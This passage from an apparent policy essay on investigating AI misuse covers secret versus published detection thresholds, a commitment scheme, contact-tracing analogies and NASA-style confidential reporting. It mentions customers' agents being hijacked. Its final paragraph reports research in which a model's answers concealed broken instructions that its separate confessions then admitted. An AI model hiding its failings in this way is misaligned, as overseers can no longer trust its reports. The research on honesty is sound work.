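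Secrecy has limits because employees may leak a threshold and outsiders may work it out by experiment. In 2005, John Bethencourt, Jason Franklin and Mary Vernon showed in simulations that an attacker could locate a network's secret internet sensors in less than a week by comparing their own traffic with the network's public statistics. A provider that publishes daily counts could give away its methods in the same way, so it should delay the counts and group them into broad categories.

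The stronger objection to secrecy is that it keeps the public from checking the rule. A provider could lower its threshold for customers from one country, or change it after seeing whose accounts were involved, and nobody outside would know. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Similarly, a provider could publish how it chooses thresholds and keep only the current numbers secret.

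The provider could also prove later that it had not changed the thresholds. Before each month begins, it would combine that month's thresholds with a long random number and publish a digital fingerprint of the result, which would not reveal the thresholds. When the provider releases the thresholds and the random number a few months later, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches. An independent auditor would still have to confirm that the provider actually used those thresholds.

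The escalation trigger, by contrast, should be public because it determines when analysts may open somebody's account, and people need to know the rule to object to it. Publishing it also gives away less than publishing a numerical threshold, because an attacker who knows that a provider requires a second source still doesn't know how to prevent one from appearing.

### Punishment and cooperation

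Sewage testing works whether or not people approve of it, but contact tracing depends on what patients choose to tell investigators. If naming a friend might get that friend arrested, many patients will name nobody. The effect grows along a chain of infections. If each person has an 80% chance of naming the next, investigators can follow four links 41% of the time. If fear of punishment reduces that chance to 50%, they succeed only 6% of the time.

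A criminal investigation can also restrict what health officials learn. Jernigan and colleagues note that during the 2001 anthrax attacks, many public health investigators may not have received useful information because the authorities were protecting it for a prosecution. The authorities had good reasons to do this, but people were still being exposed to spores while the police built their case.

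Investigators of AI misuse would also need cooperation, mostly from people who had done little wrong. A customer may be the first to notice that their agent has been hijacked, and a company that resells access to a model may hold the only record of who gave an instruction. If people who come forward usually lose their accounts or get sued, others have good reason to delete their logs and say nothing. The provider would then lose the second source it requires before escalating.

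Aviation has partly solved this problem with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 for US pilots and other aviation staff. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a customer who promptly reports a hijacked or malfunctioning agent, while leaving the police free to pursue whoever hijacked it. It would not persuade deliberate attackers to cooperate.

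Penalising an AI model during training for what it admits can also discourage honesty. To avoid this, OpenAI researchers in December 2025 trained a model to follow each answer with a confession, which they rewarded only for being honest. If the model admitted that it had broken an instruction, the score for its answer did not fall. The model often confessed to failings that its answer had concealed.
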